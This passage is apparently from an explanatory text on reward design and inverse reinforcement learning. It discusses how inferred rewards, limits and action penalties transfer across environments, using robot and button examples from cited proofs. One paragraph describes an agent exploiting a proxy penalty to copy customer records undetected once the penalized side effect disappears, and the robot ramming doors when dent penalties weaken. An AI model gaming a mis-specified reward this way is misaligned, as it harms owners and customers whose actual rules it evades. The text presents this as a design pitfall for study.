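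Limits cause a related problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which an expert has two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Without a limit, the expert would take the second action 88% of the time, but a safety limit allows only 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will conclude that the second action's reward is only ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than the first's, instead of 2. An imitator using this estimate matches the expert exactly, because the missing 0.9 acts as a penalty on the second action. But if the owner lifts the limit, the expert goes to 88% and the imitator stays at 75%. If the owner tightens the limit to 50%, the imitator still stays at 75% and breaks it.

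The delivery robot's shortcut has the same problem, because the right penalty depends on the length of the permitted route. A designer who moves the robot to a new building should therefore keep the same limit and let the algorithm find the penalty again. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward is guaranteed to work for every nearby set of transition probabilities and every limit only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.

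### One task in several environments

Sometimes no single reward produces the desired behaviour in every environment, even when the designer knows exactly what that behaviour is. In a proof by Abel and colleagues, an agent starts in one of two rooms at random and should press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In the first environment, button 1 leaves the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons have the opposite effects.

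A state reward can work in either environment alone, but no single state reward works in both. In the first environment, pressing the right buttons keeps the agent in room 1, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for being in room 1 and −1 for being in room 2. In the second, pressing the right buttons keeps the agent in room 2, so the designer has to reverse the two rewards.

A reward on actions can specify this task, since giving 1 for pressing the right button in each room works in both environments and in any other with the same rooms and buttons. Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards on actions fail for some other tasks, and they do fail for the following ranking of policies. Suppose a robot passes doors A and B one step apart, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner considers one ram equally bad at either door, worse than none and better than two. If the robot reaches A first,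 penalties of 0.9 at A and 1 at B give a return of −0.9 for one ram at either door. In a building where it reaches B first, the same penalties give −1 for ramming B and −0.81 for ramming A. For the penalties to work in both buildings, the penalty at A would have to be 0.9 times the one at B, and the penalty at B 0.9 times the one at A, so both would be zero.

A designer who can list the environments in advance can test for this by adding each environment's constraints to the linear program that finds a reward for one environment. The program then returns a single reward that works in all of them, if one exists.

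### Rules that should survive the move

The two buttons suggest that some rewards on actions are *more* portable than rewards on states. Suppose the owner objects to ramming, but the designer penalizes dents because they are easier to check. In a building with wooden doors, nine rams in ten leave a dent, so a penalty of 5 per dent averages 4.5 per ram. If the time saved by ramming is worth 1, the robot turns the handle. In a building with steel doors, only one ram in fifty leaves a dent, so the average penalty falls to 0.1 and the robot rams every door. A penalty of 4 on ramming itself would be the same in both buildings, and the robot would turn the handle in both.

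The same goes for a command that a software agent must never run, such as one that copies customer records. If the command leaves a temporary file on the test server, a designer could penalize the file instead of the command. If an update then makes the command delete that file, the agent can copy records without a penalty, and it is still penalized whenever another program leaves a similar file.

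An inferred reward that depends only on states can't capture such rules, since it can't explain why an expert always turns the handle instead of ramming the door. Fu, Luo and Levine also prove that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state, but their proof assumes that the true reward does too, so it doesn't apply when the owner dislikes ramming.

A rule on actions can still fail when the robot or environment changes, if the action now has a different effect or name. With stronger motors, the voltage that used to push a door open gently may make the robot ram it, and a new operating system may have a different name for the forbidden command. The size of the penalty may also need to change, since ramming might save more time in a new building.

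Control costs carry over only partly when a robot changes. In the two-motor example, the energy formula 3u₁² + 6u₂² led to commands of −4 and −2. If a technician swaps the motors, the old formula still leads to those commands, which now use 6 × 16 + 3 × 4 = 108 units of energy. Splitting the same total evenly would use only 81. The owner still wants to save energy, but the formula's coefficients no longer match the motors. A penalty on measured power would have adjusted automatically.

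| Reward on actions | What ties it to the old robot or environment | What the designer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Average of an outcome, such as 0.8 for "forward" | The old chances of success | The reward for the outcome |
| Reward inferred from one environment | The old effects of each action | Demonstrations, with more from other environments |
| Bonus for a route or a gait | The conditions in which it was best | The reward for arriving, or for saving energy |
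| Energy formula | The old motors | A penalty on measured energy |
| Penalty that stands in for a limit | How much a violation used to gain | The limit |
| Rule against an act, such as ramming | Only the description of the act, and the size of any penalty | The rule |

For a term that isn't in the table, the designer can imagine that the action stops having its usual effect. Nobody would want to give "forward" a reward of 0.8 if it never got the robot to the desk, but people who dislike the noise would still object to ramming the doors even if it never dented them.
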